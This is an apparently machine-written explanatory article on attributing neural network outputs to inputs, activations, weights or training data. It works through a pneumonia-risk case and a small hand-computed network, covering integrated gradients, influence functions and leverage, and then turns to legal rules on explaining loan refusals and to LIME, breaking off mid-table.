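# Attributing a neural network's output to its inputs, activations, parameters or training data

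## Four things an output can be traced to

Attribution, in machine learning, means scoring the possible causes of a model's output. These can be parts of the input, activations (the values a model computes as it runs), parameters (the stored numbers that make up the model), or the examples it was trained on. People use the scores to check a model before they trust it, find bad training data, repair faults, and argue about who deserves credit for what a model produces. Every score depends on a counterfactual, which is a statement of what the output would have been if one specified thing had been different and others had stayed the same. Much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from leaving the counterfactual unstated.

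A medical case shows that one output can be explained in several ways. In the mid-1990s a large research project built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts why the most accurate models, which were neural networks, never reached a clinical trial. A simpler system, which produced readable rules, had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern really was in the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The project's researchers reasoned that the neural networks had surely learned the pattern too.

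Suppose such a network gives a low risk score to a woman with asthma. One could trace the score to the asthma entry in her record, to an activation that represents "lung patient, probably low-risk", to the weights that lower the score for asthma, or to the former patients in the training data who survived because they got intensive care.

### Inside a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. In this example, the input x is a patient's record of 46 facts, including her age, her temperature, and whether she has asthma (1 for yes, 0 for no). Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called parameters or weights, then adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing negative ones with zero. θ (theta) stands for all the parameters together. The results that pass from layer to layer are the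 activations. In notation close to that of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a₀ = x and aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁, θ) for each layer k. The last of these is the output, and x and θ together determine every activation.

Training is the process that sets the weights. It starts from weights chosen at random and from a training set D, which holds the records of past patients together with what happened to them. The loss is a number for how far the network's predictions lie from those known outcomes; it is high, for instance, when the network gives a 2% risk to a patient who died. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. Training nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes the gradient again, and repeats this a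 great many times. The weights at the end depend on D, so one writes them θ(D), and the output for a patient is

f(x, θ(D)).

Another method is to take the gradient of the output with respect to an input, an activation or a weight. Multiplying the gradient by the size of a change gives a first-order approximation of that change's effect and takes little compute.

The more direct way to find out whether a part matters is ablation, which means removing the part and looking at the output. A network needs a number in every slot, so "removing" a part means replacing its value with another number, called the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: zero, the average over the population, a value drawn from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image.

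The choice of baseline can matter more than it seems to. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. A baseline of zero therefore stands for a healthy heart. The population average, which sounds safer, is at most about 18 beats a minute, because 91% of the entries are zero and no recorded rate is much above 200. Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer, readable model to these data, and its predicted risk is high for rates between 10 and 30. Replacing a patient's heart rate with the average to remove its effect may well give the model the heart rate of a dying patient.

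A score measured against a baseline also does not necessarily show how the output would respond to a change in the input. Suppose a patient has a recorded heart rate of 20. Her heart rate gets a positive score against the baseline of zero because it raises the predicted risk relative to that baseline, but increasing it to 60 would lower the predicted risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) makes the general point that a positive score does not imply that increasing the input would increase the output, and that a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the input.

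### Four choices

An attribution is well defined once somebody has fixed four things:

1. the quantity explained (the risk score, the loss, the probability of one word);
2. the candidate cause (an input, an activation, a weight, a training example);
3. the change imagined (deletion, replacement by an average, a slight increase);
4. what is held fixed while the change takes place.

For training data, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues for this kind of definition. It defines the influence of a training example in terms of the behaviour measured, the intervention on the example, and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model. Influence is then the expected value of the behaviour under the new model minus its value under the actual one. Two methods that differ in any of these three estimate different quantities, so they can disagree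 without either being wrong.

Their best evidence comes from a logistic regression, roughly a network with a single layer, trained on small images of clothing. The model was simple enough for them to compute the counterfactuals exactly. Removing a training image and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of the images. Changing the quantity explained, from the loss on the test image to the raw score for a class, also changed the rankings. Taking one training step on an image gave a ranking that had almost no correlation with the one from letting the model settle at a new optimum after a tiny change in that image's weight. A logistic regression is much simpler than a language model, but the exact computation rules out estimation error as the cause of these differences.

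The same thing happens with internal parts. *FlyHack* (2026) tested attribution scores on a vision model whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections between an animal's neurons. It compared the scores with the measured effect of altering each connection in turn. Scores designed for setting a connection to zero agreed poorly with the effects of a different replacement (0.19 on one measure), while first-order scores designed for that replacement reached 0.88. Both kinds of score ranked the most important connections high, but the scores designed for zeroing were a poor guide to the sizes of the effects.

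The table lists the choices for the example of the woman with asthma. In every row, the quantity explained is her risk score, and a prime (′) marks whatever has changed.

| Kind of attribution | Candidate cause | Change imagined | Held fixed | Effect on her risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | The asthma entry in her record | Set the entry from 1 to 0 | Her other entries; all weights | f(x′, θ(D)) − f(x, θ(D)) |
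| Activation attribution | One value inside the network as it processes her record | Replace the value with the one from a patient without asthma | Her record; all weights | f(x, θ(D); a ← a′) − f(x, θ(D)) |
| Parameter attribution | The weights that connect asthma to lower risk | Set those weights to zero | Her record; all other weights | f(x, θ′) − f(x, θ(D)) |
| Training-data attribution | Former patients with asthma | Train again without them | Her record; the other patients; the training procedure | f(x, θ(D′)) − f(x, θ(D)) |

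Each of the four differences is the changed output minus the actual output. If removing a part gives a positive difference, that part had been lowering her score. Some methods subtract in the opposite order, so it is worth checking the sign convention before comparing two methods.

"Held fixed" excludes anything downstream of the change. A new record produces new activations, and a new training set produces new weights and, through them, new activations. What lies upstream stays as it was, so in the parameter row the altered weights θ′ may be weights that no training set would have produced.

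The question of whether asthma "mattered" to her score can have several defensible answers. Changing her asthma entry to 0 and rerunning the trained network will probably make her score jump. Deleting the asthma column from every record and training again may hardly change her score, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 inputs and a new network could learn much of the same pattern from them. Leaving out one of the 9,847 former patients in the training set that Caruana and colleagues used is likely to have a tiny effect.

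For some causes, it is hard to list everything that must be held fixed. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats re-running a language model without an item of outside information as the reference standard for whether the item influenced the answer. This assumes that the item can be removed without changing the task, which is easy for a user's passing suggestion but much harder for the conversation so far. In retraining, two runs on the same data from different random starting weights end with different weights, so a comparison of single runs mixes the effect of the missing patients with chance. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with a harder case, in which the learner affects which data it gets next, so changing one example also changes later ones. This would happen at a hospital that admits patients on a model's advice and trains the next model on the results.

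Fixing the four choices at least makes an attribution testable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such a test in its definition of an interpretable model. The scores alone must predict how much an intervention will change the output, and the prediction must match the measured change within a stated tolerance.

### Activations and weights

Many researchers would merge the table's rows for activations and parameters. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish attribution to features (here, parts of the input), to training data, and to "components", which may be neurons, layers or circuits (subnetworks that do a particular job). This grouping suits their argument that the three fields share techniques. But their component methods include both replacing activations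 during a run and searching for weights to mask out, which are different interventions.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program and its activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. Overwriting a value in memory affects the run in progress, while editing the program affects every later run.

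Replacing an activation while the network processes the woman's record may raise her risk score, but the next patient's run starts from an unaltered network. A change to a weight stays in the network for every patient. The pneumonia project's logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and Caruana and colleagues note that one could easily correct this by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or to a positive number. That edit would change the prediction for every asthmatic. The new weight would apply to other patients too, but their predictions would stay the same because the weight is multiplied by a 0 in their records. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss applications, where model editing alters parameters and steering adds something to the activations during a run.

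The evidence differs accordingly. If replacing one activation raises one patient's score, that value mattered in that run. The result doesn't show whether it matters for other patients, or whether the same weights have other functions elsewhere. It also doesn't show that this was the only place where the replacement would have worked, since, as Joshi and colleagues point out, several internal routes can produce identical effects. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half used stronger causal language than the methods supported. That figure is rough because language models did most of the labelling and agreed with one another only moderately.

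### What the model relied on and what causes the outcome

All four kinds of attribution concern the model, and without further assumptions they don't support conclusions about pneumonia. An input attribution for the woman with asthma may be correct in finding that the asthma entry lowered her score. That would still be a bad reason to send her home, because asthmatics with pneumonia are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital, according to Caruana and colleagues. Changing an entry in her record is a different intervention from changing her illness or treatment, and only the first takes place inside f.

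Researchers use the word "intervention" both for changing the process that generated the data and for changing what the model receives. Joshi and colleagues use the first sense when they class the evidence from input attribution as merely associational, because nobody intervenes on that process. *Did the Model Use That?* uses the second sense when it defines influence by intervention. These positions don't conflict, provided that one says which system the change applies to.

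The scores may leave out the actual cause of the asthmatics' survival. Intensive care was not among the 46 inputs, so no input attribution could have assigned it a score. A cause that is among the inputs can also score low. *FADO* (2026), which trains a network to estimate the effects of manipulating features in the world, gives an example of a feature that has little importance for prediction but a large causal effect.

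In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues measured this mismatch by simulating customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so that they knew the true effect of every factor. They then trained a model to predict renewal. The model gave higher predictions to customers who reported more bugs, although reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one made renewal less likely. This happened because the customers who most needed the product both reported more bugs and renewed more often. Discounts slightly increased renewal, but the model associated them with customers leaving because the sales staff gave the largest discounts to the least interested customers. These associations are fine for forecasting revenue, but they mislead anyone who reads the scores as advice on what to change.

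Some input attribution methods deliberately reflect correlations in the data as well as the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, then scored body mass index, which the model never received. A method that alters inputs one by one, ignoring their correlations, gives body mass index a score of zero. A method that credits an input with what it reveals about the others gives it a positive score, because body mass index is correlated with waist size and the other inputs. Chen and colleagues argue that either can be right, depending on whether the question is about the model or about the world that produced the data. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, the second method recovered more of the 40. That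 makes it the better way to choose genes to test in the laboratory, though it can also select genes that are only correlated with the ones that matter.

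## One small network with all four attributions worked out by hand

A network with two inputs and two trained weights is small enough to carry out every kind of change and compare the result with what the attribution methods predict. The network receives x = (x1, x2) and computes two hidden values, which are its activations:

h1 = min(1, x1 + x2) and h2 = x1.

Its output is

f = θ1·h1 + θ2·h2.

The unit h1 outputs the sum of the inputs, capped at 1. Once the sum reaches 1, the unit is saturated and more input doesn't change its output. The weights into h1 and h2 are all fixed at 1, so training sets only θ1 and θ2. There are three training examples.

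| Example | Input x | Hidden values (h1, h2) | Label y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 4 |
| C | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 4 |

Training uses least squares, so the trained weights minimize the total loss, where the loss on one example is ½(f − y)². If several pairs of weights tie, training selects the pair with the smallest θ1² + θ2² (the minimum-norm solution). A and B have the same input, so the network gives both the same output, θ1. Their combined loss is smallest when θ1 is the mean of their labels, 3. The output for C is θ1 + θ2, and θ2 affects no other example, so setting θ2 to 1 fits C's label of 4 exactly. The trained weights are therefore θ = (3, 1).

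We will explain the output for the input (1, 1), which is not in the training set. The inputs add up to 2, but h1 is capped at 1, so the output is 3·1 + 1·1 = 4. Because of this cap, the hidden values are (1, 1), the same as for C, whose input is (1, 0). The network therefore gives both inputs the same output whatever θ is, which explains most of the results below.

### Inputs

Setting x1 to 0 gives the input (0, 1) and lowers the output from 4 to 3. Setting x2 to 0 gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at 4. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. The drops from removing each input separately add up to only 1, compared with 4 for removing both, because either input alone keeps h1 at its cap.

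Near (1, 1) the output is 3 + x1, so its gradient with respect to the inputs is (1, 0). Multiplying by a change of −1 in each input gives predicted effects of −1 and 0, which match the effects of removing each input alone. Checking the gradient scores by ablating one input at a time would therefore show perfect agreement but would not reveal that h1 supplies three quarters of the output. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, treats ablation as the ground truth for such checks, though it also warns about inputs that matter together but not individually. The software library Captum can ablate inputs in groups, according to its *Algorithm Descriptions*. Ablating both inputs together would reveal the full 4 here, but with thousands of inputs somebody has to guess which groups to try.

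*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a unit just like h1, at the same input (1, 1), to show that gradients and single removals can both miss a saturated signal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simpler example with one input, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0.

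Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance that each input travels:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

From the baseline (0, 0), the line to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the inputs add up to 2α. Until α reaches ½, h1 is still rising, so x1 acts through both hidden units and x2 through one, and the gradient is (3 + 1, 3) = (4, 3). After that h1 is flat and the gradient is (1, 0). Each gradient applies to half of the line, so

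IG₁ = ½·4 + ½·1 = 2.5 and IG₂ = ½·3 + ½·0 = 1.5.

The scores add up to 4, which is the output at (1, 1) minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Completeness makes x2's score of 1.5 a share of the total, not the effect of removing x2, which is still 0. This share depends on the path. If x1 rises from 0 to 1 before x2 does, x1 gets 4 and x2 gets 0. In the opposite order, they get 1 and 3. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal scores, and here it splits h1's contribution of 3 evenly. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley values do, happens to give 2.5 and 1.5 as well. Changing the baseline to (0, 1) changes the scores to 1 and 0. The scores also depend on how the network behaves at points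 along the line, such as (0.3, 0.3), which may be unlike any input it will ever receive.

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a different remedy, DeepLIFT, which replaces the gradient at a saturated unit with a ratio of finite changes. Between the baseline and the input, h1 rises by 1 while the sum feeding it rises by 2, so DeepLIFT uses a slope of ½ and again gives 2.5 and 1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues object that such ratios can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function by different steps. Ordinary gradients avoid this problem, but they can jump. The gradient times x2 is 1.17 at the input (0.6, 0.39) but 0 at (0.6, 0.41), where the sum has passed 1, although the output rises only from 3.57 to 3.60. Between the same two inputs, the integrated gradient of x2 rises from 1.17 to about 1.22.

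### Activations and weights

Setting h1 to 0 while the network processes (1, 1) lowers the output by 3, and setting h2 to 0 lowers it by 1. The output is a weighted sum of h1 and h2, so the two effects add up to 4 and the gradient predicts each effect exactly.

Setting the sum x1 + x2, the internal value before the cap, to 0 also lowers the output by 3, but the gradient at that sum is 0. A first-order method therefore gives h1 a score of 3 and the sum a score of 0, even though h1 is computed from the sum. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing activations, can fail in the same way. Even when we run the network with the replacement instead of estimating its effect, the result depends on the replacement value. Setting the sum to 1, its value in the run on A's input, leaves the output at 4.

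Setting the weight θ1 to 0 also lowers this output by 3. For this run, that is equivalent to zeroing h1, but the weight change also lowers the output for (0, 1) from 3 to 0 and for (1, 0) from 4 to 1.

The weights into h1 behave like the inputs. Zeroing either one leaves a sum of 1, which still saturates the unit, so the output does not change. Zeroing both lowers the output by 3. Pruning the weight from x2 on this evidence would be a mistake, because for the input (0, 1) only that weight keeps h1 above zero, and removing it lowers the output from 3 to 0.

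### Training examples

Leave-one-out retraining means training again without one example and comparing the outputs. With three examples it is easy to leave out pairs as well.

| Left out | θ1 | θ2 | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A and C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
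| B and C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Without C, no remaining example involves θ2. Every value of θ2 then fits equally well, and the minimum-norm rule selects 0.

Leaving out A, B or both doesn't change the output. This seems to clash with the results for the weights. θ1 supplies 3 of the 4, and its value is the mean of A's and B's labels, which might suggest that A and B are responsible for most of the output.

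The answers differ because the methods hold different things fixed. Zeroing θ1 leaves θ2 at 1, while retraining lets θ2 adjust. Without A, θ1 rises from 3 to 4 to match B's label, and θ2 falls from 1 to 0 because θ1 + θ2 must still match C's label of 4. That sum is also the output for (1, 1), so removing A doesn't change the output. A and B only determine how the 4 is divided between the two weights. If we changed θ1 to 4 in the original network but left θ2 at 1, the output would be 5 and A would appear to matter.

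A and B do matter for the input (0, 1), where the output is just θ1. The output rises to 4 without A and falls to 2 without B. So chaining attributions, from an output to the weight that carries it and then from that weight to the examples that set it, can lead to a false conclusion even when each step is correct.

### The influence function

Retraining once per example is hopeless for a large model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took up a technique from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. The trick is to treat removal as the end point of a gradual change. Give example i a weight w in the total loss, so that w = 1 is the actual training set and w = 0 leaves the example out. The trained weights θ(w) minimise the loss, so the gradient there is zero:

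Σⱼ≠ᵢ ∇ℓⱼ(θ(w)) + w·∇ℓᵢ(θ(w)) = 0.

This equation holds as w varies, so the derivative of its left side with respect to w is zero too. At w = 1 that gives

H · dθ/dw + ∇ℓᵢ = 0, and hence dθ/dw = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang interpret H⁻¹ as a measure of the other examples' "resistance": the trained weights move easily in directions where moving costs the remaining examples little. Leaving the example out changes w by −1, so the first-order estimates are

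Δθ ≈ H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ and Δf ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ,

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to θ. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it describes adding weight to an example. It also uses the average loss, which adds a factor of 1/n to the estimate for removal.

For this network, the gradient of the loss on an example is its error, f − y, times its hidden values. That makes (1, 0) for A, (−1, 0) for B and (0, 0) for C, which the network fits exactly. The Hessian is the sum of the products of hidden values, and it is easy to invert:

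H = [[3, 1], [1, 1]] and H⁻¹ = [[½, −½], [−½, 1½]].

The estimated changes in θ are (½, −½) without A, (−½, ½) without B and (0, 0) without C. The gradient of the output for (1, 1) is ∇f = (1, 1), so the estimated change in output is 0 for all three examples. The estimate is correct for A and B but wrong for C, whose removal lowers the output by 1.

Some methods skip the Hessian. Zhang and colleagues describe scores that are just the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test case's gradient. The score −∇ℓᵢ·∇f, signed so that a positive value means the example pushes the output up, is −1 for A, +1 for B and 0 for C. A's score matches the effect of one further training step of size 1 on A alone, which would lower the output by exactly 1. But the scores for A and B are wrong as estimates of what would happen without those examples, because they leave out θ2's compensating move,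 which H⁻¹ accounts for. The same omission probably contributes to the mismatch that Li and colleagues found between single training steps and new optima.

Zhang and colleagues also describe TracIn, which adds up such products over the whole of training, somewhat as integrated gradients adds up gradients along a line. In this network, if training starts from θ = (0, 0) and takes small steps, C's total approaches 2, and so does the combined total for A and B. But A's own total keeps falling and B's keeps rising for as long as training continues, because their errors never vanish and pull θ1 in opposite directions. Their scores therefore depend on when training stops, even long after the weights have settled.

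### Removing an example and changing its label

If C's label is 4 + δ instead of 4, θ1 stays at 3, θ2 becomes 1 + δ, and the output for (1, 1) becomes 4 + δ. Changing A's label by δ instead moves θ1 by δ/2 and θ2 by −δ/2, so the output stays at 4.

Koh and Liang estimate the effect of replacing a training example separately from the effect of removing it. To estimate the change in θ, they subtract the old example's loss gradient from the new one's and multiply by −H⁻¹. Changing C's label by δ gives (0, δ), which is exact for any δ because the least-squares solution is linear in the labels. The influence function is therefore correct for relabelling C but wrong for removing it. The exact effects of removal and relabelling can also differ. Removing C lowers the output by 1, as does changing its label to 3, but changing its label to 10 raises the output by 6.

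This matters when looking for errors in training data. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 e-mails marked as spam or not spam, then ranked the e-mails by the estimated influence of each on its own loss. Checking them in that order uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking the e-mails with the highest loss first. In the small network, neither ranking would reveal a wrong label on C, because θ2 adjusts to fit C perfectly whatever its label, so C's loss and its estimated influence on that loss are both zero.

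### The Taylor expansion and four ways it fails

Gradient scores for all four kinds of cause come from one formula. Let u stand for whatever might change: the inputs, an activation, the model's weights, or the weights w that the training examples have in the loss. Let g(u) be the resulting output. For a change Δ, the Taylor expansion is

g(u + Δ) = g(u) + ∇g(u)·Δ + ½ Δᵀ∇²g(u)Δ + …

A first-order score keeps the term ∇g(u)·Δ and drops everything after it. For example, the common score "gradient times input" is the first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero, with its sign reversed, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) notes. The advantage of first-order scores is that a single gradient calculation covers every input or weight. The estimate is good when g is nearly linear between u and u + Δ, but this network has four places where it isn't.

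The failure at the sum x1 + x2 is called saturation. Keeping more terms of the Taylor series doesn't fix it, because the output near (1, 1) is exactly 3 + x1 and all the higher derivatives are zero. The series predicts an output of 3 at (0, 0), where the true output is 0. The value and derivatives at (1, 1) don't show that the function bends further away. Integrated gradients gets the total right because it also uses gradients from other points on the line between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

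Exact ablation can also fail when parts are redundant, if they are changed one at a time. First-order scores for several parts add up, so they cannot represent the case where x1 or x2 alone is enough. Training examples can be redundant too. If the training set contained a second copy of C, leaving out either copy would change nothing, and leaving out both would lower the output by 1. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove for linear regression that removing a group of identical examples always has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and that the ratio of the group's effect to that sum has no upper limit. They call this amplification. B and C show amplification although they are not copies, since leaving out both lowers the output by 2 while their separate effects are 0 and −1. Hu and colleagues also describe cancellation, where removing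 a further example undoes part of the effect. For example, leaving out C lowers the output by 1, and leaving out A as well brings it back to 4.

The failure for C occurs because C alone determines θ2. For any positive weight w on C, θ2 fits C exactly and the output is 4, but at w = 0 the output drops to 3. Because the output is constant around w = 1, a Taylor expansion there cannot predict the drop. Leverage, a standard measure in regression, quantifies this dependence. It is the rate at which the model's output for a training example changes with that example's own label, and it runs from 0 to 1. It equals hᵢᵀH⁻¹hᵢ, where hᵢ holds the example's hidden values. A and B each have leverage ½, and C has leverage 1. *Influence Sketching* (2016) illustrates leverage with a fitted line that follows an extreme point as the point moves.

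Whether 0 is the wrong answer for C depends on how one retrains the network without C. The minimum-norm rule gives θ2 = 0, and so does gradient descent from zero. Gradient descent from the trained weights would never change them, because they already minimize the loss on A and B, so the output would stay at 4. Koh and Liang started from the trained weights when they tested their estimates on a convolutional network. This was a sensible way to save computing time, but such a test could not have exposed the error for C.

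Few real models fit an example this perfectly, so suppose training adds a small penalty on large weights, 0.005·(θ1² + θ2²), to the loss. C's leverage falls to 0.990, and removing C lowers the output by 1.005. The influence function now predicts a fall of 0.0099, about a hundredth of the true effect. Dividing this estimate by 1 − leverage gives the correct 1.005.

This correction doesn't work for every quantity. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), a study of how far models reveal which examples they were trained on, examines the loss on the removed example itself. It shows that as leverage approaches 1, even the corrected estimate misses almost all of the change in that loss. In the small network with the penalty, the corrected estimate captures about 2% of the rise in C's loss, and the uncorrected estimate captures 0.02%. Both are too low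 because they multiply by the slope of C's loss, which is almost zero while C is in the training set.

The influence function can still work for training examples with high leverage. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, using a dataset of 20,000 patients from which they had removed all but four of the children. Three of the four had returned, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the influence function picked out the four children, each with 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. These children almost entirely determined the weight for being a child, but one had a different outcome from the other three, so the model could hardly fit them all perfectly and their loss gradients did not vanish.

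Ignored curvature is the commonest failure of the four in practice, and it comes in degrees. Gradient products ignore the curvature of the training loss altogether. The influence function includes it in H but treats H as constant, although removing an example changes H too. For A, the estimated change in θ was (½, −½) and the true change is (1, −1). The error cancels for the input (1, 1), but for (0, 1) the influence function predicts a rise of ½ where the output really rises by 1. With a weight w on A, θ1 is (2w + 4)/(w + 1), and successive terms of its Taylor series contribute ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on towards the full 1. Hu and colleagues give the exact formula for linear regression, which statisticians have known since the 1970s:

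θ without example i − θ = H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ / (1 − leverage).

A's leverage is ½, so the true change is twice the estimate. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) applies this correction to each example and adds up the results for groups. In logistic regressions on images, e-mails and sounds, the plain influence function typically underestimated the effect of removing up to 5% of the training data, while the rescaled version stayed close to the results of retraining. *Newfluence* (2025) identifies the same problem in models with about as many parameters as examples. In linear regression, if the examples determine all the parameters, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is small only when examples greatly outnumber parameters. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched retraining in a logistic regression with 55,000 images and 7,840 parameters.

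The table compares the exact changes with the first-order estimates. Gradient products have their signs reversed here, because the rows describe leaving an example out. All rows except the last concern the input (1, 1).

| Change | Exact effect on the output | First-order estimate | Reason for any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set x1 to 0 | −1 | −1 | |
| Set x2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Set x1 and x2 to 0 | −4 | −1 | Saturation, redundancy |
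| Set h1 to 0 | −3 | −3 | |
| Set h2 to 0 | −1 | −1 | |
| Set the sum x1 + x2 to 0, keeping h2 | −3 | 0 | Saturation |
| Set θ1 to 0 | −3 | −3 | |
| Set one weight into h1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Set both weights into h1 to 0 | −3 | 0 | Saturation, redundancy |
| Retrain without A | 0 | 0 (influence function); +1 (gradient product) | Ignored curvature, in the gradient product |
| Retrain without B | 0 | 0 (influence function); −1 (gradient product) | Ignored curvature, in the gradient product |
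| Retrain without C | −1 | 0 (both methods) | C alone fixes θ2 |
| Raise C's label by δ and retrain | +δ | +δ (influence function) | |
| Retrain without A, output for (0, 1) | +1 | +½ (influence function) | Ignored change in curvature |

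## Which facts about an applicant decided a refused loan

Suppose a lender approves a loan only if the applicant has a clean credit record and an income of at least 40,000 a year. It refuses a woman who has one default on her record and an income of 30,000. Either fact alone would have been enough for a refusal, just as either input to the small network was enough to keep its hidden unit at the cap. She wants to know which fact led to the refusal, and US and EU law gives her some right to an answer.

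### What the lender has to tell her

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications* of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, the lender must give the applicant specific reasons, including the principal ones, or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that her score was too low.

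The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her, but the lender must not leave out a principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

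A circular from the CFPB (2024) applied these rules to lenders that use artificial intelligence. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason to give her, even if the lender treats the profession as a sign of future earnings. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

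This circular is no longer in effect. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists it among the withdrawn documents, and the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that an earlier circular on complex algorithms was also withdrawn in May 2025. The circulars only explained how the bureau interpreted the law, though, and the regulation still requires specific, accurate reasons. The bureau revised Regulation B in April 2026, but its summary of the revision, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists no changes to refusal notices.

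Some states require more. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment of her was unfavourable. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was good.

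According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

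Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the main duties for this type of system to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is separate from those duties but depends on the high-risk category, so it is unclear whether lenders already have to comply with it.

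A US notice could simply name the woman's credit record and income. The kind of explanation the EU court suggested would tell her what would have happened if her record or income had been different.

### LIME

This lender's rule is simple enough that anyone can see from it why a loan was refused. When a model has hundreds of inputs, people need a method to find the reasons, and two of the best known are LIME and SHAP.

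LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) approximates the model near one applicant with a simple linear formula. It works as follows:

1. Describe the applicant as a list of facts, each of which is either "on" (her own value) or "off" (a substitute value).
2. Make up many variants of her by switching off different facts.
3. Run the model on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the more closely the variant resembles her.
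5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which facts are on, so that errors on heavily weighted variants count most. The coefficients are the scores.

In Zhang and colleagues' description, LIME also makes the formula sparse, which means that it keeps only a few of the facts.

Each of the two facts about the woman can be kept or replaced, which gives four variants. The substitutes are a clean record and an income of 60. The output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and each substitution multiplies a variant's weight by p.

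| Record | Income | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean | 30 | 0 | p |
| Default | 60 | 0 | p |
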